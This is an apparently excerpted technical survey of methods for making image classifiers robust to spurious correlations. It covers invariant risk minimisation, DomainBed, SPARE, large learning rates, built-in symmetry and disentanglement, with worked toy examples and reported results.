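Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires only that the developer knows which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation Φ of the input for which one classifier w is the best possible in every training environment:

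minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must minimise Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

If the share of cows on grass differs between two countries, a representation of the ground fails this condition, because the best estimate of the probability that a green picture shows a cow also differs. An estimate based on the animal's shape is the same in both countries.

Solving this problem directly is difficult because checking each candidate Φ means training a classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let Φ output the prediction itself, multiply it by a number w, and hold w at 1:

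minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

If a slightly larger or smaller multiplier would lower the loss in some environment, the derivative there is not zero and the penalty is positive. The constant λ weights the penalty.

Their main test used the coloured digits on which Pezeshki and colleagues later tried their own penalty. The label depends on whether a digit is below five, but 25% of labels are flipped at random, so the digit predicts the label 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in 80% of pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, so it predicts the label better than the digit does during training. At test time, the association between colour and label reverses.

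A linear version of this task shows how the penalty works. Let c and s be +1 or −1 according to the class that the digit and the colour indicate, and let the prediction be a·c + b·s. With squared error, the derivative is zero when

a² + b² + r·a·b − 0.5a − r·b = 0

where r is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 0.2·b·(a − 1) = 0, so either b = 0 or a = 1. But a = 1 would require b² + 0.5 = 0, which is impossible. The colour weight b must therefore be zero, and a is either 0 or 0.5. The solution a = 0.5 has the lower loss. Ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives a = 0.29 and b = 0.60, so colour decides every prediction.

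Neural networks behaved much as this calculation suggests. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% at test time. IRM reached 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% at test time. No rule based on the digit alone could exceed 75%.

Group DRO would not solve this problem if it treated the two environments as its groups. Colour is useful in both, so using it lowers every weighted average of their losses. Even with all the weight on the first environment, least squares gives colour a coefficient of 0.49 and the digit 0.35. Group DRO works on the birds because some of the groups there pair birds with misleading backgrounds.

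### Too few environments

With only one environment, the toy problem has one equation for two weights, so its solutions form a curve, and most of them use colour. Adding a second environment removes colour but may not remove a second shortcut. Suppose each picture also has a border whose shade matches the label in 90% of pictures in the first environment and 80% in the second, while the digit's colour matches it in 80% and 90%. Suppose also that the two cues err independently.

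The number of cues that match the label then has the same distribution in both environments. Both cues match in 72% of pictures, one matches in 26%, and neither matches in 2%. A classifier can follow the cues when they agree and the digit when they don't. It is 91.5% accurate in both training environments, and its output relates to the label in the same way in both, so with the right scaling the IRM penalty is zero. If each cue later matches the label only 10% of the time, accuracy falls to 14.5%. A third training environment in which both cues were weaker would expose the problem.

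Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the model is linear and the training environments are diverse enough. For d input dimensions and a representation that keeps r independent directions, the theorem requires more than d − r + d/r environments. With 100 dimensions, that means more than 199 environments if the representation keeps one direction, or more than 52 if it keeps 50. They call this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

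*Invariant Risk Minimization* proves its main guarantee only for linear models, a limit that *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also notes. The guarantee therefore does not cover the nonlinear representations that deep networks learn. The success on coloured digits shows that the method can work in a nonlinear network, but it gives no way to tell in advance whether the environments are diverse enough.

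Developers also cannot divide a dataset arbitrarily and expect useful environments. Two random halves follow the same distribution, so the penalty cannot distinguish spurious correlations from stable ones. Dividing the data by a chosen variable can create new spurious correlations or destroy the relation that the method is meant to find.

### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who introduced IRM, later compared it with well-tuned ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for methods that train on several environments and predict in a new one. The researchers trained 45,900 networks, running nine methods on seven image datasets and hiding one environment at a time during training.

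When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings using held-out data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. The best method, which matches the mean and covariance of the network's features across environments, averaged 67.2%. On the camera-trap photographs, where the test images came from a new location, ordinary training scored 47.2% and IRM 47.9%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit ordinary training's strong results to a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning, and they don't rule out that other methods could do better.

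The coloured digits show how much the choice of settings matters.

| How the settings were chosen | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

These figures are averages across the three environments, with each hidden in turn. IRM had a large advantage only when the researchers could tune it on the test environment, which a developer would not normally have. Tuning on held-out data from the training environments favours settings that let the network use colour, because colour still predicts the label there. Changing the training loss therefore solves only part of the problem if the developer still chooses the model by its accuracy on that held-out data.

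DomainBed is weaker evidence about shortcuts than its size suggests. In six of its seven datasets, the environments differ mainly in how the pictures look, such as photographs versus sketches, and probably not in how the pictures relate to their labels. These datasets test whether a network stays accurate in a new style more than whether it stops using a cue whose relationship to the label has reversed. Group DRO also had only environment labels in DomainBed, so it could not give extra weight to the combinations of cue and label for which a shortcut fails. The results do rule out a general claim that these methods, as they stood in 2020, improved accuracy in new environments.

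### Finding the exceptions early

Labels for groups or environments are often unavailable, but the network's own behaviour can substitute for them. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that a network learns an easy spurious feature first. For two-layer networks, the paper proves that a spurious feature's early contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared size and to the difference between its frequencies in the two classes. If the spurious correlation is strong enough, the network therefore soon produces different outputs for majority examples and exceptions.

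In the two-weight model, the majority and the exceptions had margins of opposite sign after a single step. Their method, SPARE, looks for such a gap within each class:

1. Train the network normally for one or two passes through the data.
2. Cluster the examples of each class by the network's outputs, choosing the number of clusters by how well they separate.
3. Continue with batches that sample examples from small clusters more often, using weights based on the inverse of cluster size.

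SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on the bird pictures and 90.3% on the celebrity pictures, without group labels for the training examples. Its largest advantage was on pictures of city and country cars with two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Earlier methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut tended to increase reliance on the other. On the car pictures, SPARE scored 76.9%, compared with 55.8% for the next best method without group labels, 75.2% for group DRO and 28.4% for ordinary training.

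These benchmark results still depended on some group labels, because Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues used a labelled validation set to decide when to form the clusters. On a subset of ImageNet with no known shortcut, they instead inspected the clusters from a few early passes by eye and found that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects. Using SPARE's clusters raised accuracy on frogs without their usual background from 80.8% to 92.3%, while overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%.

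The method depends on the network learning the spurious feature noticeably sooner than the core feature, and this did not happen in Qiu and colleagues' staircase tasks. A small cluster may also be a rare variety of the class, such as a bird with unusual plumage. Sampling such a cluster more often may do no harm, but it does not address a shortcut.

### Larger steps

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues tested an even simpler change in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025). They raised the learning rate, the size of each gradient step, and otherwise trained as usual. Accuracy on data without the spurious association generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. This happened on coloured digits, pairs of digits and digits combined with photographs, with five kinds of network. Worst-group accuracy followed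 the same pattern when they fine-tuned a transformer on the celebrity and bird photographs.

They argue that large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly while it still relies on the spurious feature, so it misclassifies the exceptions with high confidence. Suppose 95% of cases have a margin of 1 and 5% have a margin of −1. Under the logistic loss, the exceptions account for 18% of the total loss. If all the outputs become five times as large, the exceptions account for about 98%, even though no one has labelled them as exceptions. With small steps, the network can keep the spurious rule and memorise the exceptions.

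Across several datasets, networks in which the exceptions made up a larger share of the loss were also more accurate on the unbiased test data. This fits the explanation but is only a correlation, and Barsbey and colleagues say they do not have a complete account. When they also considered how far they could compress the network, tuning the learning rate worked as well as or better than tuning batch size, momentum or weight penalties, or using two specialised training methods. In their main tests, the core feature always predicted the label, and 2.5% to 10% of training examples were exceptions. They leave the effect of several simultaneous shortcuts to future work.

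Training with a large learning rate requires no group labels, but choosing the best rate for a particular task may require them, because ordinary held-out data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger rates also improved ordinary accuracy on standard photograph datasets, which suggests that tuning on ordinary data will sometimes favor the larger rates that reduce reliance on the shortcut.

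### Unknown and known invariances

Arjovsky and colleagues describe IRM as a way to discover unknown invariances from data, whereas convolution and data augmentation enforce known ones. The earlier four-pixel example shows the difference most clearly. Its training data contained only one picture of each class, so there are no exceptions to give more weight to and no second environment to compare. The methods in this section therefore can't use the data to tell that position is spurious. A designer who already knows that moving a picture doesn't change its class can remove the shortcut by building in shift symmetry.

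Building in shift symmetry did not help when the shortcut was colour. To block that shortcut, the designer would have had to think of building in a symmetry for swapping red and green. A method that compares environments could find the problem without anyone suspecting colour, provided that the strength of the association between colour and label varied enough between them.

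## Whether built-in symmetry helps on shifted data

Built-in symmetry helps on shifted data only if the shift consists of transformations in the symmetry group and the network can label the original picture without the information that the symmetry removes. Experiments on unseen positions and orientations mostly support this. Results are more mixed for datasets in which objects usually appear in one orientation, because orientation can then help predict the label.

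### Positions and orientations missing from training

In *Group Equivariant Subsampling*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested this on autoencoders, which compress a picture and then reconstruct it. They trained the networks on 6,400 pictures of simple coloured shapes, all in the top-left quarter and turned by less than 90 degrees. They then measured how accurately each network reconstructed hearts in other positions and orientations, leaving out squares and ellipses because those look the same after some rotations.

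An ordinary convolutional autoencoder did poorly on these pictures. An autoencoder with full shift symmetry reconstructed hearts equally well in every position, but not in new orientations. One that also had quarter-turn symmetry handled both. Quarter turns were enough because the training pictures covered angles below 90 degrees, and every other angle is one of those plus some number of quarter turns.

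Another network used convolutions that were equivariant to shifts and quarter turns, but it also failed because of subsampling, the step most convolutional networks use to shrink their internal maps. Suppose a layer outputs (0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the next step keeps every second number, starting with the first. The result is (0, 3, 0, 0). If the picture moves one place to the right, the layer outputs (0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the same step gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which no longer contains the 3.

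Xu and colleagues instead choose which positions to keep based on where the largest number is. In the shifted row the 3 is in the fourth place, so the network keeps the second, fourth, sixth and eighth numbers and gets (0, 3, 0, 0) again. It also records which set it kept, so the decoder can put the shape back in the right place. A designer who builds symmetry into the convolutions but not the subsampling therefore loses the exact guarantee.

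Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, studied world models, which predict what will happen after an action. An encoder turns an observation into a code, and a predictor computes the next code from the current one and the action. Wang trained the models on a 90-degree range of orientations and tested them on others, using the error

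Σ ‖predicted next code − actual next code‖² / Σ ‖actual next code − current code‖²

The error is scaled so that a model that always predicts no change has an error of 1. If the encoder and predictor are both equivariant, rotating the scene and the action rotates the current, actual next and predicted next codes together. Rotation preserves the distances between them, so the error stays the same. For example, if the codes are (1, 4), (3, 4) and (3, 3), the error is 1/4. A quarter turn changes them to (−4, 1), (−4, 3) and (−3, 3), and the error is still 1/4.

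This holds for any weights, even before training, so the equivariant model's constant error only checks the code. The informative part of the experiment is the comparison with the unconstrained model. The table gives the errors for simulated 3D objects.

| Training examples | Equivariant model, any orientation | Unconstrained model, familiar orientations | Unconstrained model, random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
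| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.03 |
| 64 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 2.07 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
| 512 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 3.15 |

With 512 examples, the unconstrained model had half the equivariant model's error on familiar orientations but seven times its error on random ones. The unconstrained model also had about seven times as many parameters, which probably helped it on familiar orientations. Because of its symmetry, the equivariant model was about as accurate on new orientations as on familiar ones, but its accuracy was only moderate on both.

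Wang found a similar pattern in recordings of a real robot arm. The two models had almost the same error in the original orientation, 0.003 for the equivariant model and 0.004 for the unconstrained one. Random rotations multiplied the unconstrained model's error by 11.4 and left the equivariant model's error unchanged. But Wang rotated the recordings on a computer instead of filming the arm in new orientations, so the test could not show any effect of gravity.

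Data augmentation removed most of the difference. When Wang trained unconstrained models on rotations from the whole group, their error on new orientations was only 1.06 to 1.46 times their error on familiar ones. The large gaps in the table therefore come mainly from one model having information about rotation that the other lacked. Only the models with built-in symmetry had exactly the same error on new and familiar orientations. These were all small experiments that Wang ran on a laptop.

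Exactly equal performance on rotated tasks also depends on whether the rest of the system treats all directions alike. Wang used the models to plan how to push a block in a simulator. With a planner that treated all directions alike, rotating the task left the equivariant model's final angle error unchanged and raised the unconstrained model's by 3.7 degrees on average. When the planner instead limited movement to a square range of actions, which favors some directions, rotation changed the equivariant model's error on individual tasks by up to 34 degrees, although the average change was close to zero.

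### Testing a dataset for preferred orientations

Rotating Wang's simulated scenes did not change how the objects behaved, and their orientation gave no unfair clue to the answer. Many real datasets are less even-handed. A mug usually appears upright, for instance, although it is still a mug upside down. This is distributional symmetry breaking, and Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, proposed a way to measure it:

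1. Split the dataset randomly into two halves.
2. Apply a random transformation from the group to each example in one half.
3. Train a small network to tell which half an example came from.
4. Measure its accuracy on new examples prepared in the same way.

If every orientation is equally common among the originals, the original and randomly turned pictures have the same distribution, and no network can tell them apart with better than 50% accuracy. Suppose instead that all the originals are upright and the group consists of rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A quarter of the randomly turned pictures are then still upright. The best classifier labels every upright picture as an original and every other picture as turned. It is right for all the originals and three quarters of the turned pictures, so its accuracy is (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875.

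For an orbit of r different pictures with probabilities θ₁ to θᵣ in the dataset, the best possible accuracy is

1 − ½ Σᵢ min(1/r, θᵢ)

If only two of the four orientations occur, and equally often, the accuracy is 0.75. If 70% of pictures are upright and 10% are in each of the other orientations, it is 0.725. With rotations by any angle, the accuracy can approach 1.

Lawrence and colleagues found strong preferences in every benchmark they tested, although the strength varied from one simulated molecule to another. On handwritten digits with quarter turns, the classifier was right 86.9% of the time, almost the maximum. It reached 93.9% on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer models of everyday objects, and 89.7% on QM7b and 98.3% on QM9, two collections of small molecules.

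Rotating a molecule doesn't change its chemistry, so these preferences must come from how people prepared the data. For example, the software that generated the shapes in QM9 has options that align molecules by default. Researchers who use such a dataset may not know about the alignment, and testing on ordinary held-out data will not reveal it.

### The same constraint on two test sets

Lawrence and colleagues then compared networks on the original test sets and on randomly rotated copies. The table gives the accuracy on digits and ModelNet40. A network with built-in rotation invariance gives the same answer when its input is rotated, so it scores the same on both versions of each test set.

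| Network | Digits, original | Digits, rotated | Objects, original | Objects, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, no augmentation | 98.8% | 40.7% | 78.1% | 16.9% |
| Unconstrained, trained on rotated copies | 97.6% | 97.6% | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Built-in invariance | 98.0% | 98.0% | 60.1% | 60.1% |

On the ModelNet40 objects, built-in invariance lowered accuracy by 18 points on the original test set and raised it by 43 points on the rotated one. The unconstrained network had learned to use orientation, which helps identify an object as long as people align the 3D models the same way. Orientation becomes a spurious cue when the objects are rotated, so accuracy on one test set isn't enough to judge whether the constraint is a good idea.

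A developer has to estimate how often rotated inputs will occur after deployment. If a share p of the objects are randomly rotated, the unconstrained network's expected accuracy is 78.1 − 61.2p percent, which falls below the invariant network's 60.1% when p exceeds about 0.3. For the digits, the threshold is only about 0.014, because the invariant network is almost as accurate as the unconstrained one on upright digits. This small loss of accuracy is surprising because an upside-down 6 resembles a 9, but most handwritten 6s and 9s evidently differ in other ways too.

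Augmentation and built-in invariance had similar benefits and drawbacks in this comparison, though augmentation scored about two points higher on the objects. Lawrence and colleagues did not aim for the best possible accuracy with either method, so a difference this small could easily change with better-tuned networks.

On the molecules, by contrast, symmetry improved accuracy on both the original and the rotated test sets, even though the dataset has strong preferred orientations. One task was to predict the dipole moment, an arrow describing how electric charge is distributed across the molecule. On the original QM7b test set, the average error (in thousandths of an atomic unit) was 100 for the unconstrained network, 52 with augmentation and 41 for an equivariant network. On rotated molecules, the unconstrained network's error rose to 161, while the augmented network's was 53.

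To explain the difference, Lawrence and colleagues measured how well orientation alone predicts the label. They computed each example's orientation with an untrained equivariant network and trained a second network to predict the label from it, then repeated this with randomly rotated examples. On ModelNet40, accuracy was 12.5% with the original orientations and 8.9% with random ones, an improvement by a factor of about 1.4. For the molecular properties they tested, the factor was between 1.02 and 1.05. It rose to 3.5 when they turned each QM7b molecule so that its dipole pointed along a fixed axis, and there an unconstrained network did better than an equivariant one.

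This explains why equivariance need not hurt on aligned molecules, but not why it helps. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the symmetry is useful at a smaller scale, because the same small group of atoms can occur at many angles within aligned molecules. On QM9, the accuracy of their classifier test fell from 98.3% for whole molecules to 65.9% for small neighbourhoods of atoms. On ModelNet40, it fell from 96.6% for whole objects to 55.6% for patches of ten points. Their explanation is plausible, but equivariance lowered accuracy on ModelNet40 even though small parts of its objects have this symmetry too. Whether equivariance helps overall probably depends on how much useful information the orientation of the whole object adds.

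Lawrence and colleagues recommend checking both measures before choosing an equivariant method. They have not found a threshold for the second measure above which equivariance stops helping. Neither measure can separate core features from spurious ones, because both describe only the data the developer already has. They give the same result whether orientation predicts the label because of a catalogue's conventions or for a reason that will still hold on shifted data.

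### Correlated features in regression

Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem on the benefit of averaging assumes that transformed inputs are as likely as the originals. Lawrence and colleagues analyzed linear regression without this assumption. They kept the true function invariant, so any harm comes from the input distribution, not from a false symmetry.

Suppose we want to predict a quantity that equals an object's size a plus some noise. The model also receives b, the object's distance to the right of the centre. Reflecting the picture changes the sign of b but not a, so the core feature a is the invariant one. In the training data, large objects tend to be on the right, with a correlation of 0.95 between a and b. Both features and the noise have a variance of 1, and there are 13 training examples. The table shows the expected squared error of three linear models, excluding the noise in new labels.

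| Model | Original pictures | Reflected pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on both features | 0.20 | 3.90 |
| The same model, averaged over reflections after training | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Least squares on the invariant feature only | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Because a and b almost always rise and fall together, the data determine the sum of their weights much better than each weight separately. If the weight on a is too high, the weight on b is usually too low, and the two errors nearly cancel. Reflecting the pictures reverses the sign of b, so the errors add up. Averaging after training removes b from the model, so nothing cancels the error in a's weight. This makes predictions five times worse on the original pictures and almost four times better on the reflected ones.

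Training with only the invariant feature avoids the problem. In this setting it has the same effect as unlimited data augmentation. Lawrence and colleagues prove that it always does at least as well as unconstrained least squares on the original distribution when there are clearly more examples than inputs and no penalty on the weights. With σ² for the noise variance, n examples, d inputs and d₀ invariant directions, the expected errors are

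σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1) with the constraint, and σ²d/(n − d − 1) without it

The guarantee no longer holds when there are more input variables than training examples, which is closer to the situation of a large network. Lawrence and colleagues analysed data that varies mostly along a few directions, each an equal mixture of an invariant and a non-invariant feature. If there are fewer of these directions than training examples and the two kinds of feature are coupled strongly enough, augmentation increases error on the original distribution.

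The extra error comes from noise in the labels. A model with more inputs than examples fits this noise exactly, mostly by using the many directions in which the inputs hardly vary. Having more of these directions lets the model spread the noise more thinly, so it affects predictions less. Invariance removes many of these directions. For example, with 100 examples, 20 strongly coupled directions, 1,000 inputs and 200 invariant directions, a standard approximation gives an error of 0.36σ² without augmentation and 1.25σ² with it.

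The comparison would change again on reflected data. The unconstrained solution with the smallest weights splits each coupled weight equally between the invariant feature and its partner. If a transformation reverses the partner's sign, the two contributions cancel and the unconstrained model predicts roughly zero, while the invariant model's prediction stays the same.

This result is about linear regression, whereas the networks in Lawrence and colleagues' experiments learn their own features. It still shows that building in a true symmetry can lower accuracy on the original distribution, so a developer who sees accuracy fall after building in a symmetry cannot conclude that the labels violate it.

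### Assuming a symmetry until the data contradict it

The choice would be easier if the network could learn which symmetries to keep. Mouli and Ribeiro (2021), in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, start with a list of known transformation groups and assume, unlike ordinary training, that each one leaves the label unchanged unless the training data contradict this.

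The argument for this assumption is based on how people collect data. Curators try to include the kinds of variation that matter for the task and may leave out the rest. If a dataset contains many kinds of animals but every photograph is upright, the missing orientations are weak evidence that orientation doesn't affect the label.

The method divides a layer's possible weights into components according to the symmetries they satisfy. For example, in a picture with a left and a right pixel, each with a red and a green value, one group swaps left and right, and another swaps red and green.

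| Weights on red left, red right, green left, green right | What the component computes | Symmetries it satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Total brightness | Both swaps |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Red minus green | Left–right swap |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | Left minus right | Red–green swap |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | Whether colour differs by side | Neither swap alone |

Any set of four weights is a combination of these components, so the layer loses no flexibility. Training adds a penalty based on the component in use with the fewest symmetries. The penalty is the number of components with more symmetries than that one, plus the number of components in use with equally few. A layer that uses only total brightness has a penalty of 1. Using red minus green raises it to 2, and using the last component raises it to 4.

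In the earlier example, red As have one bright pixel and green Bs have two, so total brightness separates the classes. The penalty therefore favours a rule that ignores colour and classifies a green A correctly. If the task is to separate ripe from unripe tomatoes of equal brightness, total brightness fails, and the network learns to compare red with green despite the larger penalty. A network with the colour swap built in could not make that comparison.

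Mouli and Ribeiro tested the method on 12 tasks with images and sequences. The image tasks used handwritten digits and three transformation groups: quarter turns, vertical flips, and reorderings of the red, green and blue channels. In one task, the network had to name the digit and its colour. The training digits were all upright and unflipped but came in every channel order, and the test digits were also rotated and flipped. In other tasks, colour was irrelevant and the training digits came in only one channel order. The sequence tasks followed the same design with lists of numbers, where swapping certain positions changed the label and swapping others did not.

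Standard networks failed when the test required a new invariance, including when only colour changed, but otherwise did well. Networks with every symmetry built in failed whenever the label depended on one of the transformations, because a network that ignores colour, for example, cannot classify by colour. The new method had high accuracy throughout, so it selected the right symmetries in these tasks, although someone still had to supply a list that included them.

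The colour tests show that an invariance can remove a colour shortcut when the shift rearranges the channels. The result may not hold for changes in lighting or camera settings, because these are more gradual and often affect parts of a picture differently.

The method also needs training data in which the core feature alone predicts the label almost as well as all the features together. Mouli and Ribeiro choose the strongest penalty that keeps validation accuracy within 5% of the best. On Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits, ignoring colour would lower accuracy on ordinary validation data by about ten points, so the method would probably reject the colour symmetry. When a spurious feature predicts the label better than the core feature does, training on a single environment leads the method to drop the wrong symmetry.

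Building in invariance to the right group may not be enough if its transformations combine with others. In another experiment, Mouli and Ribeiro trained a network to predict how far a picture had been turned. They made the network exactly invariant to horizontal shifts, and it learned the training pictures perfectly. For the test, they shifted each picture by 20 pixels before turning it, and accuracy fell to 75%. A quarter turn converts a horizontal shift into a vertical one, which the network was not built to ignore. They prove that this failure cannot happen if undoing the turn, shifting and turning again always amounts to another shift in the group. For quarter turns, a group with both horizontal and vertical shifts would meet this condition.

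### Imposing the wrong symmetry

A symmetry is wrong if the transformation changes the label. If the transformation only discards a useful convention, such as an object's usual orientation, the symmetry is inconvenient but not wrong. ModelNet40 is an example of the second case, since an upside-down chair is still a chair. The organ scans that Ali and colleagues tested may be another, since an organ's usual orientation helps identify it.

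Lawrence and colleagues describe another case in language models trained to generate crystals. The training data list each crystal's atoms in an order that has no physical meaning, but shuffling the atoms during training made the generated crystals worse. They trained a classifier to distinguish shuffled lists from the originals, and it was right 95% of the time. The original lists evidently follow conventions, which probably make the next atom easier to predict. A developer who wants only to generate more such lists gains nothing by removing these conventions.

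Wang tested a case where the assumed symmetry was false. He changed the simulation so that objects also shrank along one fixed axis. This breaks rotational symmetry because the effect depends on an object's orientation. An equivariant model of this kind cannot represent a direction that stays fixed when everything else turns. Wang then measured errors on new orientations, using newly simulated cases because rotated copies would have had the wrong answers.

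With 512 training examples, strengthening the effect from zero to its maximum raised the equivariant model's error from 0.44 to 0.84. The unconstrained model's error fell from 2.25 to 0.94, because the shrinking was easy to learn from any orientation. Even at maximum strength, the equivariant model was therefore slightly more accurate, despite its false symmetry. It had the lower median error in all 25 combinations of five strengths and five training-set sizes, but one was practically a tie and no single difference was statistically significant.

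On familiar orientations, the unconstrained model did better at every strength once it had at least 32 examples. Compared with no symmetry, a partly false symmetry can evidently improve accuracy on unfamiliar orientations while reducing it on the data that a developer normally checks. The errors given here for Wang's comparison do not include an augmented network, so they do not separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of information about rotations.

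### Backgrounds, hospitals and writing style

None of these experiments tests whether built-in symmetry helps when the background, the hospital or the writing style changes. Such shifts cause many of the best-known shortcut failures, and the theory gives little reason to expect symmetry to protect much against them.

A group's transformations must be reversible and must apply to every input. Replacing grass with sand does not easily meet either condition, because the original grass cannot be recovered from a picture of sand, and the animal must be located before the background can be replaced. Building in rotations might make a network more likely to rely on the grass, because grass looks much the same at every angle while an animal's outline does not. An experiment on the bird photographs could test this guess.

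A new hospital may change several things at once. Its staff may position patients differently, which a symmetry for shifts and small rotations could partly handle. Its scanner may produce brighter images, and multiplying every pixel by a positive number is also reversible. Neither symmetry would stop a network from recognising a metal token. Blurring is harder to describe as a group because it loses detail and cannot be reversed. Rewording a sentence is harder still, since many sentences can express one meaning and a paraphrase rarely leads back to the exact original.

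Data augmentation has an advantage here because its transformations do not have to be reversible. A developer can train on reworded sentences or on blurred pictures, as Stojnić and colleagues did when they reduced their network's sensitivity to camera traces. The developer still has to know which changes to include.

Symmetries of individual objects are closer to a change of background, because they allow one part of a scene to move while the rest stays still. Wang tested this in simulated scenes whose objects did not affect one another. The model processed each object separately with the same equivariant network, and its error did not change when Wang moved or turned the objects independently. A model that processed objects separately but had no rotational symmetry also handled new arrangements, though turning the objects multiplied its error by about 17. For a single unconstrained network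 that received the whole scene, new arrangements multiplied the error by 4.7 and new orientations by about 10.

The simulation had already separated the objects, but a photograph does not separate a cow from the field behind it. When Wang made the objects exert forces on one another, rotating just one changed what happened next, so only rotations of the whole scene remained exact symmetries. Those rotations still did not change the equivariant model's error, but on familiar scenes its error was 0.30, compared with 0.07 for an unconstrained model.

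A direct test of whether built-in symmetry reduces reliance on the background would train three networks on anima photos from some camera traps. Two would differ only in their built-in symmetry, and the third would use augmentation. The test would then compare the networks at new locations and report accuracy for each combination of animal and background. If the symmetry helped only with unusual poses, the gain would be similar on familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds. A larger gain on unfamiliar backgrounds would suggest that it also reduced reliance on the background.

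## Whether separated factors generalise to new combinations

A familiar animal in front of an unfamiliar background is a new combination of factors. Researchers usually test such combinations on simpler pictures. For example, they train a network on red squares, blue squares and red circles, then test it on a blue circle, a combination it has never seen.

A code with a separate part for each factor should make this easy. Let c be −1 for red and +1 for blue, and let s be −1 for a square and +1 for a circle. A linear rule u·c + v·s + b that names the shape has to satisfy one equation for each training picture:

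- Red square: −u − v + b = −1
- Blue square: u − v + b = −1
- Red circle: −u + v + b = +1

The only solution is u = 0, v = 1 and b = 0, so the rule ignores colour and gives the blue circle the correct score of +1. Yet networks with separated codes have failed many tests of this kind.

### Squares on the right

*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) trained several kinds of VAE to reconstruct pictures, leaving some combinations of factors out of training. The table shows the tests on dSprites.

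| Missing from training | Could the networks draw the missing pictures? |
|---|---|
| Ellipses of one size range, at certain angles, in the bottom right corner | Yes |
| Squares in the right half | No |
| Everything in the right half | No |

Drawing the ellipses left out of training is weak evidence of composition, because the training set still contained very similar pictures. Drawing figures in the right half when the training set had none there requires new factor values, not just new combinations. The missing squares are the closest equivalent of the blue circle, because the training set included squares on the left and other shapes on both sides. Only about a sixth of all pictures were missing in that test.

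Networks with more disentangled codes did no better on the squares. They drew the most similar shape they had seen in the square's position, while networks with entangled codes tended to draw a blob there.

Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values, each as a separate input. The decoder still could not draw the missing squares, so a badly learned code cannot be the only cause of the failure.

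*Lost in Latent Space* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, reports that Schott and colleagues tested 17 learning approaches in 2021. The models had moderate success on some artificial datasets but did much worse on more realistic ones. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes this work as evidence that many of the inductive biases commonly built into networks are not enough for networks to generalise to new combinations.

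*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) measured the same weakness in classification. It left out certain pairings of shape and size, then trained a small network to read both factors from the code of a β-VAE, which is a VAE with an adjustable penalty strength β. The scores below are adjusted so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 100.

| Dataset | Shape, random test set | Shape, new pairings | Size, random test set | Size, new pairings |
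|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 82.4 | 0.0 | 66.2 | 61.6 |
| 3D Shapes | 96.3 | 33.0 | 96.9 | 67.7 |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 90.5 | 89.0 | 77.4 | 3.7 |

On dSprites and MPI3D, the classifier predicted one factor of a new combination almost as accurately as usual but failed on the other. This is consistent with the earlier result, in which the more disentangled networks replaced a missing square with a familiar shape in the same place.

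### Separation or capacity

Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, tested whether disentanglement scores predict how well a model generalises to new combinations of factors. They trained encoders without labels on a random 10% of a dataset, froze them, and fitted linear models to the encoders' representations of 500 labelled pictures. They then tested the models on the other 90%, which contained only new combinations.

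Raising β generally improved the disentanglement scores but lowered accuracy on new combinations. Removing the penalty worked best in most cases. The layers just before or after the code were often more useful than the code. A model whose encoder converts each picture into a sequence of discrete symbols did better than the disentanglement methods.

However, a larger β also reduces how much information the code can carry, which could lower accuracy whether or not the factors are separate. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, increased this capacity by representing each factor with a vector of numbers instead of a single number. The table shows their results on 3D Shapes with the same 10% split and 500 labels. The separation score, DCI, is higher when each part of the code depends on only one factor.

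| Method | Separation, single numbers | Separation, vectors | Accuracy, single numbers | Accuracy, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 | 0.55 | 39% | 96% |
| β-TCVAE | 0.65 | 0.31 | 47% | 98% |
| SAE | 0.87 | 0.63 | 90% | 98% |
| VCT | 0.86 | 0.85 | 58% | 80% |

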